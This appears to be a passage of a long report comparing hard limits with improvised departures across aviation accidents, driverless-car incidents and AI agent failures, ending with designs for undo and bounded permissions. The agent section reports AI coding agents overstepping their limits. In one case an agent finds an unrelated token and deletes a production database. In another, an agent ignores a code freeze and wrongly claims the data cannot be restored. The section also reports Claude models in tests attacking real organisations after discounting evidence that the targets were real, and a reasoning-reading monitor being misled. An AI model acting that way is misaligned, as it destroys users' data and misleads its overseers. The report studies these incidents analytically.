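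The protection therefore seems to have helped and hindered the captain within the same few seconds. He was flying too slowly, under great stress, with the stick pulled fully back, which is the situation a stall limit is meant for. Without it, he might have stalled the aircraft and hit the water much harder. But the damping also looks like a false block, because it stopped the nose from rising to an angle that the system's own maximum allowed.

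The two official accounts differ in emphasis. The NTSB attributes the hard landing to low airspeed and judges that the aircraft performed as well as it could for its weight and configuration at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the unused 3.5 degrees. The FAA, which prepared its account with Sullenberger's help, says more directly that the protection inhibited the flare, the raising of the nose just before touchdown. The damping probably wasn't the main problem. Two seconds is very little time to raise an airliner's nose, and in later simulator tests pilots met Airbus's targets for landing on water only once in 12 attempts, even though they knew the engines would fail.

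The NTSB made 34 new recommendations. It asked for Airbus pilots to be trained that the protections can change how the aircraft responds to the stick. It also asked for a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude, and for guidelines on checklist design that consider the order of critical items, citing the auxiliary power unit as the example. It did not ask Airbus to remove the damping, loosen the protection or give pilots a way to override it. This is only a mild endorsement of the hard limit, since a landing that everyone survived gives a board little reason to demand changes to the controls of thousands of aircraft.

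### Qantas Flight 72

Three months earlier, stall protection had injured people on an aircraft that was nowhere near a stall. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three sensor units began sending brief false readings, or spikes, including some for angle of attack.

The flight computers had a filter for false spikes in the angle-of-attack data. They normally used the average of the first two of three angle-of-attack readings. If either one strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then went back to the current average. The filter removed all but two of the 42 spikes on the flight recorder. It failed only if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, because the computers then accepted the false reading.

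The flight control computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall, and pushed the nose down. The ATSB reports that the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, moved by 10 degrees, 4 from stall protection and 6 from a separate correction for high-speed flight. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. Almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

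A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. The computers then registered enough faults to put the aircraft into alternate law. This removed the stall protection, a restriction that had been one of the two causes of the dives. The captain flew to the nearest suitable airport by hand.

The designers had been more careful about false readings near the ground. Below 500 feet, the protection acts only after the reading has been too high for two seconds, and Airbus found in a simulation that the same spikes would not have pushed the nose down at that height. A similar delay at cruising altitude might have prevented the injuries, but it would also have slowed the response to a real stall.

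According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. Reviews, tests and simulations had missed the flaw because the designers had not fully considered what frequent spikes from one unit would do. As a result, the crew faced an emergency that the restriction itself had caused and that nobody had modelled. Airbus fixed the flaw by rewriting the filter.

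### United Airlines Flight 232

United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, had no envelope protection. On 19 July 1989 its tail engine broke apart, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems and with them the normal flight controls. The crew could turn the aircraft by giving one wing engine more thrust than the other, but they had much less control over height. AirlineGeeks' *30 Years Later* (2019) describes how the aircraft repeatedly dived, gained speed, climbed and slowed, losing height with each cycle. The crew reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, and crashed while trying to land. The NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* reports that 111 of the 296 people on board died. Experienced test pilots later tried the same landing in simulators and could not achieve a survivable one.

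This is the clearest unconventional recovery of the five accidents. The crew had no procedure for steering with the engines, but they did it anyway, and otherwise everyone would almost certainly have died. No restriction prevented it, because each engine had its own thrust lever for ordinary reasons, such as shutting down one that catches fire. If the designers had simplified the cockpit by linking all the engines to a single lever, the crew would have had no way to steer, and no test of normal flight would have revealed the problem.

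### American Airlines Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, an Airbus A300 climbing out of New York flew into the turbulent wake of another airliner. The first officer responded by swinging the rudder, the movable surface on the tail fin, hard from side to side several times, and the fin broke off. The crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) attributes the accident to unnecessary and excessive rudder inputs, which put more load on the fin than its design allowed for. The A300 had a system that reduced how far the rudder could move as speed rose, but it did not stop the pilot from repeatedly reversing the rudder, which built up the load. Because the system worked by shortening the travel of the pedals, a small push at high speed was enough to use all the available rudder, which made excessive inputs easier to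 make.

The other contributing factor was American Airlines' training programme, which taught pilots to recover from extreme and unusual positions. The board concluded that elements of it contributed to the first officer's inputs. He seems to have used an emergency technique on a routine disturbance. In the break-even rule, this is a false alarm and counts towards h, the chance of a harmful action on an ordinary day. The experiments with damaged robots and skidding cars could not have revealed this danger. The NTSB also warned that pilots can learn something false from simulators, and suggested that simpler methods, such as a basic computer display, might be safer for some of this training.

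The board members disagreed about whether the training or the rudder design mattered more. The board's staff had listed the training first, but the final report put the rudder design first. Two members voted against the change, according to a footnote in a later NTSB letter.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft were flying towards the same point at the same height over southern Germany. A controller working alone noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, which communicate with each other, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed the system's instruction and the Russian crew kept following the controller's, so both aircraft descended. They collided near the town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on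 board died.

The collision-avoidance system only gives instructions, so the Russian crew were free to ignore it. They were obeying a person with authority over them, not improvising. German investigators found that the rules at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory about what a crew should do when that person's instructions conflicted with the system's. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system.

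Überlingen provides an argument for predictability that the other four cases do not. Either aircraft could have avoided the collision by descending, as long as the other did not descend too. The collision avoidance system gives each crew a manoeuvre that is safe only if the other crew performs theirs. When agents depend on each other like this, one agent's deviation from its assigned action can make another's correct action fatal, even if both are competent.

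### Placing the accidents among the four outcomes

Only Qantas 72 fits one of the four outcomes cleanly.

| Accident | Closest outcome | Why the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| US Airways 1549 | A restriction prevents harm, and also causes some | Nobody knows whether the captain would have stalled without it |
| Qantas 72 | A restriction causes harm | A second mechanism added to the dive |
| United 232 | An off-list action saves | No restriction excluded the action |
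| American 587 | An off-list action harms | The limit allowed the rudder inputs |
| Überlingen | An off-list action harms | The crew ignored an instruction, not an enforced limit |

None of the five accidents involved a crew saving the aircraft by overriding a hard limit, or a hard limit clearly causing deaths by blocking the only escape. Five well-known accidents are not a representative sample, so they are little evidence of how often either happens.

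### What accident reports leave out

When a limit on the pilot's commands works, there is usually no accident to investigate. If an A320 pilot pulls too hard in a gust and the computers prevent a stall, the flight simply continues. The NTSB documented the stall protection on Flight 1549 in detail only because geese had already disabled the engines. The failure on Qantas 72 produced several official reports. Counting reports would therefore give one clear case against the limit and one that partly supports it.

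Qantas 72 should be weighed against all the stalls the protection has prevented in those 28 million flight hours, but accident files can't show how many there were. Qantas 72 killed nobody, so if the protection has prevented even one fatal crash on that fleet, it has saved more lives than this kind of failure has taken.

Accidents that happen after the limit stops working give some idea of what it prevents. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic, and the aircraft went into alternate law. One of the pilots then held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Stall protection would probably have stopped him if the aircraft had been in normal law with good data. But relying on the limit may have left the pilots less able to avoid a stall without it, so the accident is not simple evidence for hard limits.

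People remember the rescues that worked. Flight 232 became a standard example of good teamwork. Four years earlier, the crew of Japan Air Lines Flight 123 had also lost all their hydraulics. They kept their badly damaged Boeing 747 in the air for about half an hour, partly by varying engine thrust, before it hit a mountain and 520 of the 524 people on board died. In 2003, a cargo crew in Baghdad landed safely using engine thrust alone. Because the damage was different each time, these three cases are little help in estimating how likely the technique is to work.

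The bias can make improvisation look either less or more successful than it is. Suppose that, of 100 crews who improvise in an emergency, 50 land without damage, 10 crash with some survivors, and 40 crash with none. If the accident files contain only the 50 crashes, improvisation appears to save people 20 percent of the time. In a collection of famous rescues, it appears to work every time. The true rate is 60 percent. That rate is s in the break-even rule, and neither set of records would provide it.

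Hindsight also distorts how people judge each decision. After Flight 1549, investigators used simulators to test whether the aircraft could have reached a runway, and found that it could only if the pilot turned back immediately after the bird strike. When one simulator pilot waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew needs to assess the damage and choose a plan, the attempt failed. The NTSB therefore concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival. Without that one run, the same tests could have made the captain's decision look like a mistake. If he had lost control on the river and people had died, far more critics would probably have said he should have tried to reach a runway.

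American 587 has the reverse problem. If the fin had held, the first officer's rudder inputs would have caused a few rough seconds in a routine climb, and the airline would have had little reason to change its training. Other pilots may well have made similar inputs and landed safely without anyone writing a report.

### From trained pilots to AI systems

The evidence about the limits applies to AI much better than the evidence about the people, because how a limit works does not depend on who or what is at the controls. The faulty filter on Qantas 72 would have overridden an AI pilot just as it overrode the captain. A limit on the size of each movement would also miss a dangerous series of movements by a robot.

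The improvisers' success applies less well to AI systems. Sullenberger had 19,663 hours of flying experience and had flown fighters for the US Air Force before joining an airline. He also knew in advance what the auxiliary power unit would do. An AI system might get far more practice in a simulator, but the language-model agents that Jha and colleagues tested showed no such judgment when they met ordinary errors. United 232 is therefore weak evidence for giving such an agent more freedom in an emergency. American 587 may be the closer parallel, because the first officer took drastic action when little was needed.

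Pilots also differ from one another, whereas an operator may run the same AI policy on thousands of machines. A first officer who misuses the rudder can destroy one aircraft, but a policy with the same flaw could repeat the mistake wherever the same conditions occurred, which makes a hard limit more valuable. Flaws in the limit would repeat too, although engineers can correct them everywhere at once, as Airbus did when it rewrote the filter.

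The good record of envelope protection is better evidence for shields on vehicles than for permission policies on software agents. Engineers can measure the angle at which a wing stalls, and that limit holds on every flight. There is no comparable fixed limit beyond which reading another file or contacting another person becomes dangerous.

The advice to tell pilots about their limits probably applies to AI agents too. The crew of Flight 1549 did not know that the protection could damp a command at low speed, and the agents in Boundary-Bench did not know their limits either. An agent that knows its limits can at least plan around them, for instance by keeping its speed up so that the stall protection never activates.

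Investigators could restore the version of an AI system that was running before an accident and replay the last few minutes hundreds of times, with and without the limit on its actions. They could then measure how often the limit saved the aircraft and how often it hindered recovery, at least for that emergency. They can't do the same with human pilots, because a captain remembers the emergency, and the pilots who tried the river landing in simulators knew what was coming.

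## Incident reports on driverless cars and software agents

A company that runs driverless cars can replay a crash with different software. Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, did something similar after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. It spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and simulating similar collisions. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car would have stayed where it first stopped if it had been running the corrected software. It drove on because Cruise had programmed it to move out of traffic after certain collisions.

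### The Cruise pull-over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph (35 km/h). The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The fullest account is in Cruise's (2024) filing to California's utilities regulator, and the filing includes an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The table gives times from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

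| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.8 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

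Exponent judged that the car might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the first collision at once, and that a human driver probably would have hit her too. It criticized what the car did in the seven seconds after it first stopped.

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based partly on the point of impact on the car. Just before the collision, the relevant laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It treated a side impact as less severe and responded by pulling over to the outermost lane. If it had recognised a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. Correctly identifying her as a person would not have changed the response, because after a collision the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian.

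The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move, even after a side impact. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software therefore classified the car's position as unsuitable for stopping. The car drove on towards a better place to stop, reaching 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

The car stopped because one of its rear wheels had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction, and not because it had recognised her. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

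Pulling over was a fallback, and it did harm, but giving the car more options was not the obvious remedy. The software could already have kept the car still, which was the right action, but it pulled the car over instead. Restricting the car further, so that it had to stay still after hitting anything other than a vehicle, would have prevented it from dragging the woman. However, a car that stops in a live lane can cause another crash. Cruise updated its collision-detection software rather than banning pull-overs.

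The recall covered 950 driverless systems with software dating back as far as October 2021, and all of them had the flaw. Cruise said its review took three weeks partly because the circumstances were so rare. The company could have tested the pull-over in thousands of ordinary side collisions without finding the problem.

The dragging was also nearly left out of the public account of the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report is in the same filing, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors about what Cruise had told officials. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's staff played or tried to play a full video at the meetings but did not point out the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept officials at three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. Journalists saw only a video that ended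 just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

Anyone who relied on that shorter video would have correctly blamed the Nissan's driver but learned nothing about the fallback. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash. The safety researcher Koopman (2024), who analysed the same documents, reports that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce. Harm from a fallback is easy to overlook when something else started the emergency, and Cruise, which had the data, had a strong interest in drawing attention to the other driver.

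### Waymo cars waiting for an answer

Two years later, driverless cars in the same city caused problems by stopping. A fire at a substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before going. This check is an approval prompt whose fallback is stopping, so the car waits until somebody answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company added these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

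They also seem to have worked for the first five hours of this one. In a reply to state regulators, Waymo (2026) describes no notable problems at dark signals until about 5 pm, when requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

Such a queue can grow fast. Suppose 20 workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 50, the queue grows by ten cars every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a worker.

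The real queue may have been worse than this arithmetic implies. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of workers would cause. Some of the cars were also blocking each other, he notes, so answering a car at the back of a line would not help until the car at the front had moved.

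According to Waymo's own figures, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars drove in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic jams. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, but that figure counts a 40-minute wait the same as a two-minute one. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo declined at a public hearing in March 2026 to disclose how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

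The city's records give a better idea of the harm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list 42 separate reports about driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another fully blocked a street that a fire engine needed. One public transport vehicle was 41 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city used the hotline to get stalled cars moved, but it was overloaded at the same time as the remote workers.

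The queue cannot explain every incident. Firefighters found a Waymo in their way at the burning substation at 2.20 pm, hours before the requests piled up. The count of 42 is probably too low, because city staff were dealing with the emergency and had little time to record which vehicles were in the way. Reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, a step that turns away new passengers but does not move cars that are already stuck.

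The break-even rule treats each journey separately, which makes a check like Waymo's look almost harmless. One car that waits two minutes at a junction delays its passenger by two minutes. When hundreds of cars wait together, they hold up buses, ambulances and one another, and the total harm is far greater than the sum of that many ordinary waits. A designer who measured the check's effects only on normal days would therefore badly underestimate the harm it can cause.

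It is also unclear how many of the waits were necessary. Waymo told the regulators that it would take an expert review of each stop to be certain whether the car had needed help. The company could start by counting how often its remote workers refused to let a car proceed. If they almost never refused, most of the waits were unnecessary, although the few refusals could still have prevented serious crashes.

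Waymo's changes mostly relax the check. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars more context, so they ask for confirmation less often. A sudden jump in requests about dark signals also sets off an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. SFCTA adds that Waymo has begun to prioritise urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training.

These changes should help in the next blackout, but an earthquake or thick smoke could leave every car needing help with a different problem at once. Smith notes that if the outage had also cut off wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote help. San Francisco wants regulators to require each company to have an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet and to test that plan in exercises with the city. Such an exercise would at least show how remote workers cope with hundreds of simultaneous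 requests, which smaller outages had not revealed.

### Cars that entered closed lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on freeways, driving into places they should have avoided. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The report says the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

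The first cause looks like a recovery that went wrong. A car entered a closed lane to get away from a hazard, and workers could have been on foot there. A hard rule against driving between cones might have prevented that, though it would need an exception for when police officers wave traffic through. The rule would not have helped with the second cause, because a car can't apply it to a closure it hasn't recognised.

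Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. The new software is better at recognising construction zones, weighs them more heavily against other hazards, and slows the car down when it may be in one. Waymo also enabled its remote workers to do more to help a car that enters a zone by mistake. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, saying they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless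 cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, which was the second pause in California that year.

The ban sets a fixed limit on where the cars may go, so it works whether or not a car recognises a cone. It also prevents all the freeway trips that would have gone smoothly, and moves those passengers onto city streets with pedestrians and cyclists. The June software update was better targeted, but the problem recurred within five months.

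No single level of caution would have prevented all these incidents. Cruise's car would not have dragged the woman if it had stayed still when unsure, but Waymo's cars did stay still when unsure during the blackout, and they blocked junctions in San Francisco. A rule to keep moving would have cleared those junctions but might have sent more cars into roadworks. The cars needed to tell these situations apart, and in each case the restriction or fallback depended on a distinction that the software could not make reliably.

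### A database deleted in nine seconds

Software agents have fewer physical dangers to recognise, but a single command can do a great deal of damage. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate area for testing changes. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found some login details that did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.

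The agent had no credential for that, so it looked for one and found a token in an unrelated file. A token is a string of characters that gives a program access to an account. The agent used this one to send Railway a single delete command. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups in the same volume were gone. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, ordinary errors also led agents to search through files unrelated to the task.

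Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. Railway confirms that the token had far more power than that job needed. Abdelwahab explains in the company's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token gave access to everything in the user's account.

The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane complains that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating them did not make the right choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have helped, because Crane needed to manage the domains of his live service, and a token for the live project might still have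 been able to delete the live database.

When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was running on a backup that was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payments, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware both report that Railway later recovered the whole database. The company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters.

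Several limits could have changed the outcome, and some of them already existed in part.

| Limit | In place on 24 April? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive commands | Yes | None, because the agent did not follow them |
| Sandbox that hides unrelated files | Apparently not | The agent would not have found the token |
| Token for one project or environment | Available, but not used | Depends on whether it covered the live database |
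| Token for domain changes only | Apparently not available | Railway would have refused the command |
| Confirmation that an agent cannot give | No | A person could have stopped the deletion |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | Only on Railway's dashboard | PocketOS could have undone the deletion |

A token limited to domain changes is the clearest answer, because it would have worked however badly the agent misjudged the situation. Crane wants this kind of token and a confirmation step outside the agent's reach, such as a text message. The confirmation is less certain to work because people approve almost every prompt they see. However, someone who has to type a volume's name is more likely to notice which volume it is.

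The delay has the advantage of taking no action away. People who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to change their minds, but there was no delay when a program sent the same command. Railway knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee explained that deletion by a program's command was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs.

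In the break-even rule, an undo period lowers H, the damage from a harmful action, and leaves s, the chance of a successful improvisation, almost unchanged. It is therefore a very attractive limit where it is possible. It would hinder someone who had to erase leaked medical records at once, and it cannot recall an email or a payment already sent.

The rules in the table's first row were instructions and did not restrict what the agent could do. Cursor's standard prompt and PocketOS's project settings both contained warnings against destructive actions. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. This answer is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, although many readers took it as a confession. A language model can write a plausible explanation from the record of the session, just as an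 outsider could.

### Deletions with other causes

Two months earlier, Claude Code had destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, a site for technical courses. Its operator, Alexey Grigorev, describes the accident in alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using the agent to deploy changes to a website with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure automatically. The agent deleted all the automatic backups and the database itself, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Support staff at Amazon Web Services, which hosted the site, helped him restore the database in about 24 hours, but he had to upgrade to a support plan that adds 10 percent to his bill.

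This agent had not sought extra access. Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Cleaning up duplicates requires permission to delete, so a token limited to that task might well have allowed the accident too. A separate lock on the live database would have been more useful, as would a careful review of the list of items before the agent deleted them. Grigorev wrote that he had relied on the agent too much by letting it both prepare the changes and carry them out.

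In July 2025, a Replit agent that was helping the technology investor Jason Lemkin build an app deleted a live database against instructions. Lemkin says he had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent first told him that a rollback could not restore the data, which appears to have been misleading. A user who believed that might have given up on recoverable data.

At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the operation that deleted the data also deleted the ordinary backups, and each company recovered only with help from its hosting provider. An agent trying to repair the damage alone would have had neither the backups nor the provider's access, so freedom to improvise would have helped it little.

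### Test incidents with real targets

An agent that deletes a live database by mistake was usually wrong about what was real. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which this kind of error had more serious consequences. During security tests, Claude models gained access to the systems of real, unrelated organisations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment let the models reach the internet.

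Anthropic found that the models pursued their task recklessly, tending to discount signs that their surroundings were real and to interpret the evidence in ways that let them carry on. They did not try to hide what they had done, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models were only told in a prompt that they had no internet access, and the restriction that should have made this true was missing.

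Anthropic searched about 481 million records, mostly from training and testing, and found no other incident as serious. The models also lacked the safeguards included in Anthropic's products and had been instructed to attack something, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do anything similar.

These incidents are more informative about judgment. An agent allowed to break a rule in an emergency first has to decide whether there is an emergency. The models had to decide whether their surroundings were real, and they leaned towards the answer that let them finish the task. An agent under pressure to finish could easily make the same kind of mistake and treat an obstacle as an emergency.

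A reviewer not involved in the task may judge better. Separate copies of one model were much more likely to recognise that a system was real when Anthropic showed them the same results one at a time, without the history. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which does not see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth. A different monitor, which reads the agent's reasoning, would have missed the worst of the three because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as a simulation.

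### Departures that prevent harm

All of these incidents became public because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often an AI agent prevents harm by doing something nobody had planned. Official records have the same limitation, because manufacturers file recall reports to describe defects and California's count of stoppages covers cars that fail to move. Neither would include a driverless car that mounted a kerb to let an ambulance past.

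Two events in these incidents look a little like rescues. The wheel-speed fault ended the dragging in San Francisco, but the stop it triggered was a pre-set response to the malfunction, not to the dragging. In the security tests, one of Anthropic's models stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. That was the right decision, but stopping had always been available to the model, and it was ending harm that it had started.

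Showing that an agent prevented harm takes more evidence than a good result. Suppose an agent managing a company's servers finds a leaked password at night and locks the account, although its permissions are meant to exclude changes to accounts. If the server's logs show a stranger trying the password ten minutes later, and nobody on duty could have acted in time, the agent probably prevented a break-in. If nobody ever tried the password, the agent may only have locked out a colleague. The company could not settle the question from the agent's own report, and it would also need to know how often the agent locks accounts without good reason.

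Replays could also help show whether a single successful rescue was luck. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the incidents, sometimes with altered evidence, to see whether they would act differently. The model that had broken off its attack continued it in most of the replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

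## Trials of designs that allow controlled departures

If an agent's rescues depend partly on luck, it needs limits, but a limit without exceptions also prevents rescues that would have worked. Several designs apply a limit by default and let the agent act outside it under specified conditions.

A single emergency can show how these designs differ. Late at night, the disk that holds an online shop's order database is filling up, and the database will stop in ten minutes. The agent may restart services and redirect traffic, but neither frees any space. Deleting a 600-gigabyte table of old activity logs would save the database, but the agent has no permission to delete tables. It also can't be sure the logs are worthless, because an auditor might need them.

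### Actions that the agent can undo

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a team of language-model agents that repairs cloud services without waiting for a person. The system may try almost any repair that it can reverse. It first records the current state, then runs up to 20 commands and scores the result:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × lost capacity,

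where each w is a weight. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo agent works backwards through the commands and restores the recorded state. Severity may rise during the attempt. In one example, moving work off a machine raises it from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and the system keeps the change. A bad update raises it from 15 to 30, and the system reverses it.

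Chen and colleagues tested the system on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Repeated attempts, without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Retrying hardly helped unless the system first cleaned up after the failed attempt. Railway's 48-hour delay only limits the damage from a bad deletion, but undo also raised the success rate here, because the agent could keep trying from a clean state, much as the damaged six-legged robot could try one gait after another. The sample is small, and the results on a second set of problems are less convincing. STRATUS solved 9 of those 18 problems, but Chen and colleagues point out that in eight problems it relied on restarts that cleared the artificial faults. A restart may not fix a real configuration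 error.

The system blocks commands that it cannot undo or swaps them for ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. That swap might save the shop's database, but copying 600 gigabytes at 500 megabytes per second takes 20 minutes, and the agent has only ten. The severity score could also mislead the system, because it counts alerts and not missing records. If the agent moved a table that the shop needs only at the end of the month, the score would fall and the system would keep the change.

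*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) lets the agent propose only seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service, limiting traffic or restoring an earlier configuration. Each has a defined way to repeat, reverse or compensate for it, and a small trusted program checks every proposal before running it. In tests with injected faults, an agent with ordinary command-line tools made the service markedly worse in 27 of 30 trials. The restricted agent did so in none of 30, although its true rate could still be as high as 12 percent.

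This is good evidence for a short list in routine repairs. However, services that normally restart themselves in about 10 seconds took about 23 with the agent's help. The list would fail completely in the shop's emergency. Bindschaedler's examples of blocked requests include a command to delete a database table, which an operator must authorise separately.

Other designs change what people can check or what the agent remembers. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before an action, so a person can inspect them before approving the action. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context along with its environment but keeps information from earlier attempts, so the agent may avoid repeating a mistake. Companies already use repair agents on live systems, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cautions that every production report comes from the operator that built the agent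 and that none has been independently replicated.

### Effects outside the system

Undoing an action is much harder once it has affected someone else's system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that very few designs can reverse outside effects such as payments. Restoring an earlier state can even repeat them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a restored agent may send a slightly different version of a request it has already made, which the server may treat as new.

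*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a server carries out a request but its reply gets lost. The agent sees an error and cannot tell whether the action happened. The study included 2,880 pairs of trials, each with one normal run and one in which the reply was lost. Two small Llama models completed 83.5 percent of the normal runs. In the pairs where they completed the normal run, they recovered from the lost reply only 46.7 percent of the time. Agents that tried the request again duplicated its effect in 53.3 percent of trials, for example by charging a customer twice.

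A standard remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the server can recognise a repeat. The keys prevented every duplicate in the three tasks whose servers checked them but had no effect in six others, so the overall duplicate rate fell only to 45.4 percent. In a task that changed a database's structure, even careless retries caused no duplicates because the database rejected the second change. Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between ordinary competence and recovery in newer commercial models.

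Restoring the shop's whole database to an earlier state could therefore cause new harm, because customers who had paid since then would have receipts for orders that were no longer in the database.

### Permissions that widen on request

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose that an agent start with few permissions and rent more when it needs them. Its owner sets an envelope, the most it may hold, and the organisation's security team sets a ceiling of combinations it may never hold. Each rented permission expires automatically and draws on a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

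stiffness × Σ (hardening × power).

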